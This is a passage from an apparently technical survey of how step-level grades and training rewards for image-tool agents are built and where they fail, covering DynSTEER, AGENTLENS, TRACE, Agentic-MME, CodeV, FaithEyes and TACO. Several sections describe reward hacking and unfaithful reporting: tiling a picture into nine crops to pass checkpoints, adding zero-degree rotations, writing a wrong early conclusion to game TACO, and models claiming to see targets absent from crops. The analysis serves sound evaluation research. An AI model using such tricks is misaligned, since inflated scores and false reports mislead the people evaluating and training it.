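*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model instead of people to propose alternatives. The model writes about six plans for a task from the instruction and the list of tools, without seeing any reference solution. A program discards plans that name unavailable tools or contain circular dependencies. A step becomes a milestone if more than half of the remaining plans include it, so with six valid plans it must appear in at least four. The program then joins the milestones into a graph that records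 which must come first.

The method is cheap, and its graphs resemble those of experts. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated phone and office tasks, 84.0% of the tool operations in the generated graphs were in the experts' graphs, and the generated graphs contained 81.9% of the experts' operations. Still, the experts didn't require about one in six of the operations in the generated graphs.

Majority voting can also penalise a valid alternative method. Suppose three of six plans isolate the coins by colour and three trace their outlines. Neither method gets the four votes needed to become a milestone, so a run can use either. If the split is four to two, colour becomes compulsory and a run that traces outlines loses credit. Six plans from one model are likely to favour the same methods, so such majorities will often reflect the model's tendencies rather than what the task requires. An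 unnecessary milestone can also block credit for later steps, because a milestone counts only after all those that lead to it. If the plans made Rotate a precondition for Denoise, run B could earn no credit for the steps after Rotate.

Shi and colleagues report that their scores separate models more clearly than whole-run scores do, with 85% greater separation on ToolSandbox by their measure. But wider gaps aren't necessarily more accurate, since a grader biased against one model's style would also widen them. On a second benchmark, which covers software repairs, the new scores reversed the order of two of the six pairs of models, and the comparison doesn't show which order is right.

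*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) learns the alternatives from successful runs. Its agents repair software bugs, and a run passes if the repaired code passes the tests. For each task, the program merges five passing runs into a branching diagram, in which runs share a path until they diverge. The reference used to grade a run never includes that run. No one has to write a solution, but each task needs enough passing runs, and only 47 of the 60 tasks had them. The method therefore provides no reference for the hardest tasks, where a diagnosis would be most useful.

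It can also still misjudge good runs. Of 1,136 passing runs, it labelled 122 "Lucky", meaning that the agent reached a working repair through poor work such as blind retries or a missing test. Automatic rules then sorted 15 of those 122 into a category called "Divergent-but-Valid", so about one in eight "Lucky" runs seem to have been good runs that took an unusual route. The choice of runs to merge also affects the scores, and explained 64% of their variation in a test on one task.

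Sahoo and colleagues also tried comparing each run separately with every passing run and keeping the best match, which may work better than merging the passing runs. Given one passing and one failing run, this method ranked the passing run higher about 80% of the time, against 77% for the merged reference. The merged reference has the advantage of showing where a run left the known routes.

Successful runs with image tools are risky to use as references. Many right answers on VTC-Bench come from what the model saw in the original photograph, and merging those runs would preserve tool calls that didn't contribute to the answer as approved steps. Merging also requires a rule for when two actions are the same. Checking whether they cover overlapping parts of a file is enough for code, but overlap can mislead for crops. Suppose a sign 80 pixels wide and 80 high sits in the middle of a 100 by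 100 crop. A 200 by 200 crop around the same centre shows the whole sign, and the two crops share 25% of their combined area. Moving the small crop 50 pixels to the side cuts the sign in half, yet the moved crop shares 33% with the original. A better rule is to check whether the crop contains the sign at a readable size, which requires someone to mark where the sign is.

### Proving that no shorter route exists

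All these references show that a route works, but none shows that it is the shortest. *DetourBench* does prove this. Its tasks have a finite set of records and actions, and a program searches through every reachable situation to find the smallest number of accesses that leads to success. If that minimum is $L_o$ and a successful run makes $C$ accesses, its efficiency is

$$A = \frac{L_o}{C}.$$

No valid route can be shorter than $L_o$, so a run can't lose marks for being short. One task needs at least 15 accesses. Five models solved it on every attempt, so final-answer grading gives them identical scores. Their averages ranged from 17.0 to 21.7 accesses, or from 0.88 to 0.69 in efficiency.

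The price is that the designers have to restrict the task until such a search is possible. One task about dispatching freight has 35 records and actions with 45 links between them. A single crop has far more possibilities. In Agentic-MME, the crop tool takes the corners of a rectangle on a scale from 0 to 1000. Even with whole numbers only, there are

$$\binom{1001}{2}^2 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{11}$$

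possible rectangles, before the model has made a second call. Besides, whether a crop is sufficient depends on what the model can read in it, so an image question has no single minimum that holds for all models. The nearest practical substitute is the deletion test, which shows only that a particular chain has no spare steps.

Even an exact minimum isn't a fair target for a model that has to search. The program that computes $L_o$ has access to the whole task, while the agent must open some records to find out that they are wrong. The annotators who wrote the human solutions in Agentic-MME had a similar advantage. An annotator who chose the small sign that the question is about can crop it straight away. A model that looks in two other places before it finds the sign has made two extra calls, and Overthink penalises both.

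### Doing without a reference

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) grades runs without a reference. Its method, TRACE, records every tool call in a run, with its inputs and output, in a list called the evidence bank. If the answer is right, a judge model picks out the smallest part of the bank from which the answer follows, and the run's efficiency is the fraction of the bank that this part makes up. The judge also checks whether each thought follows from the evidence gathered so far and whether the agent tries something sensible after a tool fails.

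Under this method, run B gets full marks for efficiency because both of its calls support the answer. TRACE doesn't search for the shortest route, which Kim and colleagues say would be intractable to find without a reference. A model that takes nine steps, each building on the last, therefore gets the same efficiency score as one that takes two.

The judges were tested on reference trajectories from the benchmark GTA, with steps reordered where the dependencies allowed it and needless calls, invented claims and tool failures inserted. With the evidence bank, GPT-4.1 classified 94.2% of steps correctly as needed or needless, compared with 81.5% when it read the plain record. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B improved from 55.7% to 70.5%. On trajectories from m&m's, which contain no reasoning text, the evidence bank hardly helped the large models. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than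 natural ones. Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is, because if one step in ten is a planted flaw, a judge that never objects is right 90% of the time.

TRACE would need a change before it could grade a model that receives the image directly. Its evidence bank starts empty and collects only what tools return. If a model correctly reports from the original photograph that one coin lies in shadow, the bank contains nothing to support this, so the judge would probably mark the observation as a hallucination. Adding the photograph to the bank would solve this, but the judge would then need to interpret images as accurately as the model it grades.

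*τ-bench*, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, does not grade the steps. As Kamiński and colleagues describe it, the benchmark compares the final state of a database with the expected one. An agent that has cancelled the right booking passes, whatever steps it took. When the task is to answer a question about a picture, the only result is the answer, so checking the end state amounts to grading the final answer. Checking the end state is useful when the task is to produce an edited picture or to enter what a picture shows into an app.

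| Remedy | What it costs | Which good runs it still rejects | Use for image tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several references | A full solution for each route | Any route that nobody wrote down | Good for the choice of method, poor for exact arguments |
| Interchangeable tools, partial order | A list of equivalents for each step | Runs that use an unlisted tool | Good, if the operations really run and are not replayed |
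| Milestones by majority vote | A few model-written plans per task | Runs that use a minority method | Weak, if the plan depends on what the picture looks like |
| Merged successful runs | Five or more successes per task | Unusual but valid routes | Risky, because many successes contain idle calls |
| Exact minimum | A task small enough to search completely | None for being short, but search counts as waste | Impossible for free choice of crops |
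| Judge without a reference | One or more judge calls per run | Runs the judge misunderstands | Possible with a judge that sees the picture |
| End state only | An expected final state | None because of their route | Mostly the same as grading the answer |

Agentic-MME's visual checkpoints already combine some of these ideas. A judge model decides whether a returned image answers a question, so any crop that shows the sign passes, whatever its coordinates. This makes the checkpoints the most tolerant of the step scores for images, but also dependent on the judge model.

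### Judges that agree on the average

To test their judges, Wei and colleagues had three judge models and human experts regrade the same Gemini 3 Pro runs with function calls.

| Grader | Search score (S) | Visual score (V) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 28.4% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, the main judge | 29.0% | 64.1% |
| Human experts | 28.7% | 64.8% |

They conclude that the automatic scores align with human judgement. On average they do, but the averages would also be equal if the judge had wrongly passed a hundred checkpoints and wrongly failed another hundred. Suppose people pass a share $h$ of the checkpoints and the judge passes a share $j$. The share of single checkpoints on which they agree can then lie anywhere between

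$$|h + j - 1| \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - |h - j|.$$

Given their average visual scores, the experts and the main judge could agree on anywhere from 29% to 99% of the checkpoints. A judge that passed 64.1% of the checkpoints at random would produce the same average and agree with the experts on about 54% of them. GPT-4o-mini is presumably better than that, but the table can't show how much better. For someone who wants to know which step of a run went wrong, only agreement on individual checkpoints matters.

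The visual score also understates how much the judges disagree. Part of it records whether the model called the required kind of tool, which a program reads from the log, so the result is the same for every judge. Gemini 3 Pro did far better on this part than on the part where a judge examines the images. Based on the published scores for the two parts, the judged part probably makes up between a third and a half of the visual score. The 2.4-point gap between the strictest and most lenient judges would then correspond to roughly five to seven points on the judged part.

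The check also covers only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which made fewer than five calls per task here. A judge that grades it fairly could still be too generous to a model that makes twelve. Comparing individual verdicts can also reveal disagreements that the totals don't show. In MM-ToolSandBox, the judge passed only ten fewer of the 100 checked runs than the experts did, but it disagreed with them on 14.

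The wording of a checkpoint's question can also affect the grade. Some of Agentic-MME's questions require a fact, such as the name of a road, while others need only a yes or no, such as whether the crop clearly shows a red mailbox. A judge that tends to say yes will pass bad crops on the yes-or-no questions but not on the factual ones.

Judges can also disagree about which model is better. Kim and colleagues had four judges apply TRACE to the same agents. The table shows efficiency scores for five of the agents, counting only runs with a correct answer.

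| Agent | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Judge: Llama-3.3-70B | Judge: o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

All four judges rank Llama-3.1-8B last. Among the other four agents, o3-mini ranks first when Claude is the judge and last when it judges itself. Kim and colleagues average the judges' scores, which hides this disagreement and doesn't show which judge is right. A large difference between models remains when the judge changes, but a difference of three or four points may not.

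For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) made the more informative comparison, with an expert's verdict for each of 1,302 runs. It tested 12 judge models, and none was best on all five of its source benchmarks. It also found that the fixed rules of common benchmarks undercount successes, so replacing the judge with a program doesn't guarantee fairness. *DetourBench* had the same problem during its construction, when an exact string-matching grader treated different formats of the same citation as different answers and wrongly failed 38 of 61 inspected runs.

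### Buying a checkpoint with crops

A step score can also be too generous, and then a careful run looks no better than a careless one. Agentic-MME passes a visual checkpoint if any one of the returned images contains the evidence. Suppose a crop of a random part of the picture has a 20% chance of passing. If the crops are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ passes is

$$1 - 0.8^k.$$

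| Random crops | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

A model that crops ten times at random will therefore pass about 89% of such checkpoints, as many as a model that looks carefully, crops once and is right 89% of the time. The chance per crop is much lower than 20% for a tiny sign, but only 43% of the visual cues in Agentic-MME take up less than a tenth of the picture. Some of the others may be legible in a slightly enlarged copy of the whole picture, without the model having to choose where to crop.

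Instead of cropping at random, a model can run a short script that cuts the picture into a grid of nine overlapping tiles and returns all of them. Nearly any small object will be whole in at least one tile. Overthink wouldn't penalize the extra images, because it counts a piece of executed code as one interaction, however many images it produces. The same script would earn the model high marks for visual evidence and efficiency on every task.

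Wei and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that every image enters the model's context. This reasoning is fair for a search that succeeds. But a model doesn't necessarily use every image in its context, and Mini-o3 did much worse when irrelevant crops filled its context.

One result in their data fits this worry. In code mode, GPT-5-mini made 12.1 calls per task, the most of any model in their efficiency analysis. On Level 3, it also had the highest score for images that contain the evidence, 24.2% against 23.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet it answered only 8.2% of those tasks correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 23.0% correctly. GPT-5-mini may have been worse at using good evidence, so this doesn't prove that making more calls raised its score.

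Scoring the share of images that pass, instead of requiring only one, would stop the tiling trick. But it would also penalize models for searching legitimately, since a model that finds the sign on its third crop would get only a third of the credit. It would be fairer to compare each run with the same number of random crops of the same size. A pass after ten crops would then get little credit if ten random crops would have passed 89% of the time, while a pass on the first crop would keep most of its credit.

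The search checkpoints have a similar weakness, because their judge accepts broad queries as long as the results contain the expected fact. A model can raise its chances of passing by sending many vague queries, and it doesn't have to identify the fact in the results.

Models can game other scores too. A model can raise its recall against a reference by running the same stock pipeline on every picture, which would often score well against VTC-Bench's tidy references. It can raise an efficiency score by making one safe call and stopping. A grader can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of calls, and CanvasAgent gives any run with a single call a score of zero. But nearly half of Agentic-MME's tasks are on Level 1, where one image operation is enough. Under such a rule, a model that cropped the blackboard, read the line and answered correctly would score zero, though it could avoid this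 by adding a call that does nothing, such as rotating the crop by zero degrees.

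## What happens when each grade becomes a training reward?

On a benchmark, a tool call that does nothing can earn a run a few undeserved points. If developers train a model on the same score, they teach it to make more such calls. Most open models that crop and zoom learned to do so through reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on the final answer. Several teams have since added a grade for the steps or changed the training questions.

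### From a score to a change in behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program scores each run, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring runs. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several runs on the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of run $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

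A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that run, including any useless crops, and a negative advantage lowers it.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the question about the glove's material, and four are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, each right run has an advantage of +1 and each wrong run −1. One of the right runs may have zoomed in on the glove, another on a lamp post, and a third may have only reloaded the picture. They all get the same credit, so the reward does not favour the run that used its evidence.

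### Does an answer-only reward cause empty calls?

Wang, Peng and colleagues audited DeepEyes and found that most of its crops had almost no effect on its answers. They suspect that this equal credit is the cause. When a run reaches the right answer after a useless tool call, training reinforces the call too, and nothing teaches the model to stop once it has enough evidence. Testing this would take matched training runs that differ only in the reward, and they leave that to future work.

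Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tracked how the habit developed by repeating DeepEyes's training and testing the model at intervals. Its accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, although it kept calling the tool during training. It also stopped responding to what the crops showed. At first, it claimed to see the target in 51.7% of the crops that missed it, and by the end it claimed this for all of them.

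This fits the hypothesis, but DeepEyes's reward isn't based only on the answer. It includes a bonus for right answers in runs that call a tool, as Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *FaithEyes*. Without such a bonus, tool calls sometimes disappear. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, trained a model with rewards only for right answers and correct formatting. The model briefly zoomed more often, then almost stopped, while its accuracy on V\* reached 87.6%. Early zooms often landed in the wrong place and led to wrong answers, so the model did better by answering directly. An answer-only reward can explain why empty calls go uncorrected, but the model may keep making them because of a bonus or a habit from earlier training.

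### CodeV's reward

Hou and colleagues trained their model, CodeV, on a weighted sum of two grades:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r^{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, r^{\text{tool}}, \qquad r^{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t^{\text{tool}}.$$

The first grade is for the answer, and the second is the mean score of the run's $n$ tool outputs. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each output. It receives the question and the returned image, but not the code or reasoning of the model being trained, because early attempts to judge those were unreliable and expensive. Under the judge's instructions for perception questions, an image scores 1 if it clearly shows at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Obvious misuse of a tool gets a negative score. On questions that need no visual search, the tool score stays near zero apart from such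 penalties.

The answer has the larger weight. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5, and a group's two runs both answer "rubber" correctly.

| Run | What the crop shows | Answer-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The glove, clearly | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Second | A lamp post | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.125 |

With the answer-only reward, both runs get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. With the combined reward, the first run is 0.19 above the mean and the second is 0.19 below it, so training favours cropping the glove. A run that cropped the glove but answered "leather" would get only 0.5. A good crop can't make up for a wrong answer as long as the answer has the larger weight.

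However, giving a useless crop a score of 0.25 may reward unnecessary tool calls. The formula doesn't define the mean tool score for a run without calls. If that score is set to 0, a right answer without a call earns 1, while a right answer with a useless crop earns 1.125.

The next table gives the model's accuracy, then the share of all questions where it answered correctly and cropped the right object at least once.

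| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% / 49.7% | 73.1% / 24.7% | 69.1% / 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% / 34.1% | 70.1% / 20.1% | 68.5% / 7.6% |
| CodeV | 84.8% / 68.0% | 76.1% / 33.5% | 71.3% / 13.3% |

On V\*, CodeV is as accurate as DeepEyes and much more faithful. Some of the gain in faithfulness is expected, because the test measures almost the same thing as the training reward. The two use different judges, but a model trained to score well with one should also score well with the other. On the 8K images, more than 80% of CodeV's correct answers still came without a faithful crop.

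Hou and colleagues also trained versions without some of the components. The scores are averages over six reasoning tests and a set of perception tests.

| Training | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | 52.9 | 67.0 |
| Demonstrations only | 47.7 | 61.7 |
| Demonstrations, then answer-only reward | 51.2 | 67.5 |
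| Demonstrations, then combined reward | 54.2 | 69.7 |

Adding the tool score to the answer-only reward raised reasoning scores by 3.0 points and perception scores by 2.2, and it kept the model from drifting into text-only reasoning. But better crops probably don't explain all of the improvement. Over 70% of the reasoning gain comes from two of the six tests, MMMU (college exam questions) and MathVision (competition mathematics). The version without demonstrations, which hardly used tools, matched CodeV's 59.3 on MMMU.

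### A good crop, wrongly described

Zhao and colleagues instead call a model faithful if what it writes after a tool call agrees with the returned image, even if it cropped the wrong place. A run that crops the lamp post and reports that no glove is visible is faithful by this definition but unfaithful by Hou and colleagues' definition.

To test this on V\*, they replaced each model's first crop with either a correct one or a random one that missed the target, then checked what the model wrote next. FaithTwI is their own model.

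| Model | Denies a visible target | Claims an absent target | Right about the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

CodeV did best on its own developers' test, but here it does barely better than always answering that the target isn't visible. In one example, it crops the right area, wrongly reports that the target isn't there, zooms again and then answers correctly. CodeV's reward can't correct this error because the judge isn't given the model's text about the crop.

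Zhao and colleagues trace unfaithful tool use to training questions that need no zoom. If a model can answer from the whole photograph, it earns the reward whether or not it reads the crop, and as it improves, this becomes true of more and more questions. So they change the data. They generate questions about small objects with known locations, and have the current model answer each one from the photograph alone and from the photograph plus the correct crop. They keep a question if

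$$\text{acc}(\text{photo} + \text{crop}) - \text{acc}(\text{photo}) \geq \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a minimum gain. Suppose the model is right in 2 of 8 attempts from the photograph and in 6 of 8 with the crop. The gain is 0.5 and the question is useful. If the model later gets 6 of 8 from the photograph alone, the question no longer teaches it to zoom.

The reward covers the answer and the format, but not the crops. It also includes extra credit for answering correctly without tools on questions the model already answers reliably. This keeps the model answering directly when it can, which makes the estimate from the photograph alone more accurate. The team hid the evidence in 7.5% of the questions, and for these the model should reply that it can't tell.

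The resulting model scores 90.1% on V\*. On HR-Bench 8K, it scores 77.3% with tools and 71.5% without, so the crops contribute to its accuracy.

But the ablations give only limited support to this explanation. When the team removed both the selection of questions and the extra credit, leaving a reward only for the answer and its format, the model still judged 91.9% of the crops correctly. A model trained with an answer-only reward can therefore read crops accurately. When the team instead left out the 1,000 demonstrations used before reinforcement learning, the figure fell to 51.9%, and the model reported seeing the target in 96.3% of the crops that missed it. The demonstrations, some of which show how to recover from a bad first crop, seem to matter far more here than the selection of questions.

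Selection and the extra credit had a larger effect on accuracy on HR-Bench 8K, which fell from 77.3% to 71.9% without them. The type of question may also affect faithfulness. This ablation didn't test that, because it kept the team's own questions about small objects. When the team switched to DeepEyes's questions, the model almost stopped using tools by the 13th training step, so its reading of crops is weak evidence about the effect of the data.

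### The model as its own judge

FaithEyes, from July 2026, grades each intermediate image and also tells the model the result. The same model, under a separate prompt, sees the question and the image and decides whether the image helps. Wang, Xing and colleagues add this verdict and a short reason to the record of the run, and remove the image if the verdict is negative. The model can then crop again or return to the original picture. The tool reward is the share of calls that ran and helped:

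$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}.$$

If one of three crops misses, the tool reward is 2/3. Its weight is 0.2, compared with 1 for the answer reward, so it adds about 0.13 to the total reward.

Their ablation separates the two uses of the verdict. Accuracy is the average over V\* and the two HR-Bench sets. The other columns give the share of right answers with a helpful image. These shares cover only runs that produced an image, so they aren't comparable with CodeV's figures above.

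| Version | Accuracy | Helpful image, V\* | Helpful image, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4% | 86.7% | 53.1% |
| No verdict in the record | 77.8% | 78.8% | 15.7% |
| No scaling of the reward by helpfulness | 78.1% | 75.5% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 76.1% | 72.2% | 4.6% |

Scaling the reward raised the share of helpful images on the 8K pictures from 9.8% to 53.1%, but raised average accuracy by only 1.3 points. A model that often gets the answer from the photograph can produce much better crops without answering many more questions correctly.

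A model that grades itself might learn to be lenient. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, since a separate judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, also found many more helpful images. But this judge isn't fully independent, because it wrote the reasons in the examples that FaithEyes learned to judge from.

When the team raised the weight of the tool reward to 0.4 and 0.8, faithfulness hardly improved and accuracy fell, especially on reasoning. They suggest that the model was sacrificing correct answers to make tool calls that the judge would score highly. Even a small weight can have a large effect when all the runs on a question are correct and differ only in their tool reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the weight, so the tool reward alone determines which runs are reinforced.

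### Rewards that need no judge

Wang, Wang and colleagues compare each zoom with a stored box around the evidence. A zoom earns a positive reward if its overlap with the box exceeds a threshold, and a negative one otherwise. They also divide the credit within a run, so that a good zoom in a successful run gets more than a bad one. On V\*, their model answered 90.4% of the questions correctly with about one zoom per question, and its zooms hit the evidence 87.3% of the time. The answer-only version that had stopped zooming scored 87.6%, or about five fewer correct answers out of 191.

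With a threshold of 0.5, almost every early zoom failed and the model stopped zooming. With a threshold of 0.2, poor zooms earned rewards and only 75.5% of zooms hit the evidence. The team therefore starts with a lenient threshold and tightens it during training. The method also needs a box for every training question, which is why Hou and colleagues preferred a judge.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, measure the value of tool use by interrupting the run to make the model answer, once before the tool call and again after the last call and the reasoning that follows it. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, and the value is the second score minus the first. This requires neither boxes nor a judge of the images. They also give credit or blame for the answer itself, which they assign to different parts of the run.

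| Before the call | After the call | Difference | What receives the answer's credit or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2 | The whole run |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | The call and the text after it |
| Right | Right | 0 | Only the text before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Only the text before the call |

The third row avoids rewarding a tool call that changed nothing, and the last protects reasonable attempts on hard questions. Their 7-billion-parameter model averages 68.1% on 12 benchmarks, versus 62.5% for CodeV, though the two also differ in training data.

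Feng and colleagues argue that the difference is hard to game, because a model that writes its conclusion early raises both scores and so gains nothing. But a model could still game it by keeping its conclusion out of the early text, or by writing a wrong one, which lowers the first score and makes the later call look useful. The difference also includes the effect of any reasoning after the call, so a black image followed by careful thought could count as a useful crop. The audit's Visual Evidence Gain avoids this second problem by comparing the real crop with a random one at the same point in the run.

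### Bonuses, needless calls and missed ones

The simplest step reward is a bonus for calling a tool, and it has the clearest side effects. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared training without tools, training with tools and an answer-only reward, and training with tools and an extra 0.1 reward for right answers in runs that called the tool. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not previously been trained to crop images, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had.

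The bonus made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often, both on questions it couldn't answer without the tool and on those it could. The model corrected more wrong answers but also changed more right answers to wrong ones. Qwen3-VL's behaviour changed much less. Wang, Wang and colleagues likewise found that rewarding zooms increased their number but not their accuracy. Giving the reward only when the answer is right isn't a reliable safeguard either. When Wang, Xing and colleagues tried this with their helpfulness reward, up to 18% of the model's code failed to run, and the model ended up avoiding tools.

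Ma, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the change in accuracy under the answer-only reward had to do with tools. They tested each model with and without the tool throughout training and split the change since the start into two parts:

$$\text{change with tool} = \text{change without tool} + \text{change in the gap between them}.$$

The second part made up 30% of the total movement for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The calculation ignores whether each change was positive or negative, so these percentages aren't shares of the improvement. Qwen3-VL's tool-free accuracy rose faster than its accuracy with the tool, so the gap between them shrank. Training without tools produced almost the same tool-free accuracy as training with them, 64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. In using the tool, the models mostly learned to make fewer mistakes on questions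 they could answer correctly without it. They became little better at using it to answer the hard questions they still got wrong without it.

After this answer-only training, Qwen2.5-VL also missed many tool calls. On three of the benchmarks, it still failed 370 questions that it had failed from the start, with or without the tool. It made no call on 271 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of those 271 runs and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. By that estimate, missed calls account for about 60% of the 370 failures, and a bonus for calling the tool would at least encourage those calls. In the other 99 runs, the model cropped the wrong place 52 times, and 37 times it answered wrongly even though the crop showed what was needed. A reward for the right crop, such as CodeV's, would give those 37 runs full credit for their tool use.
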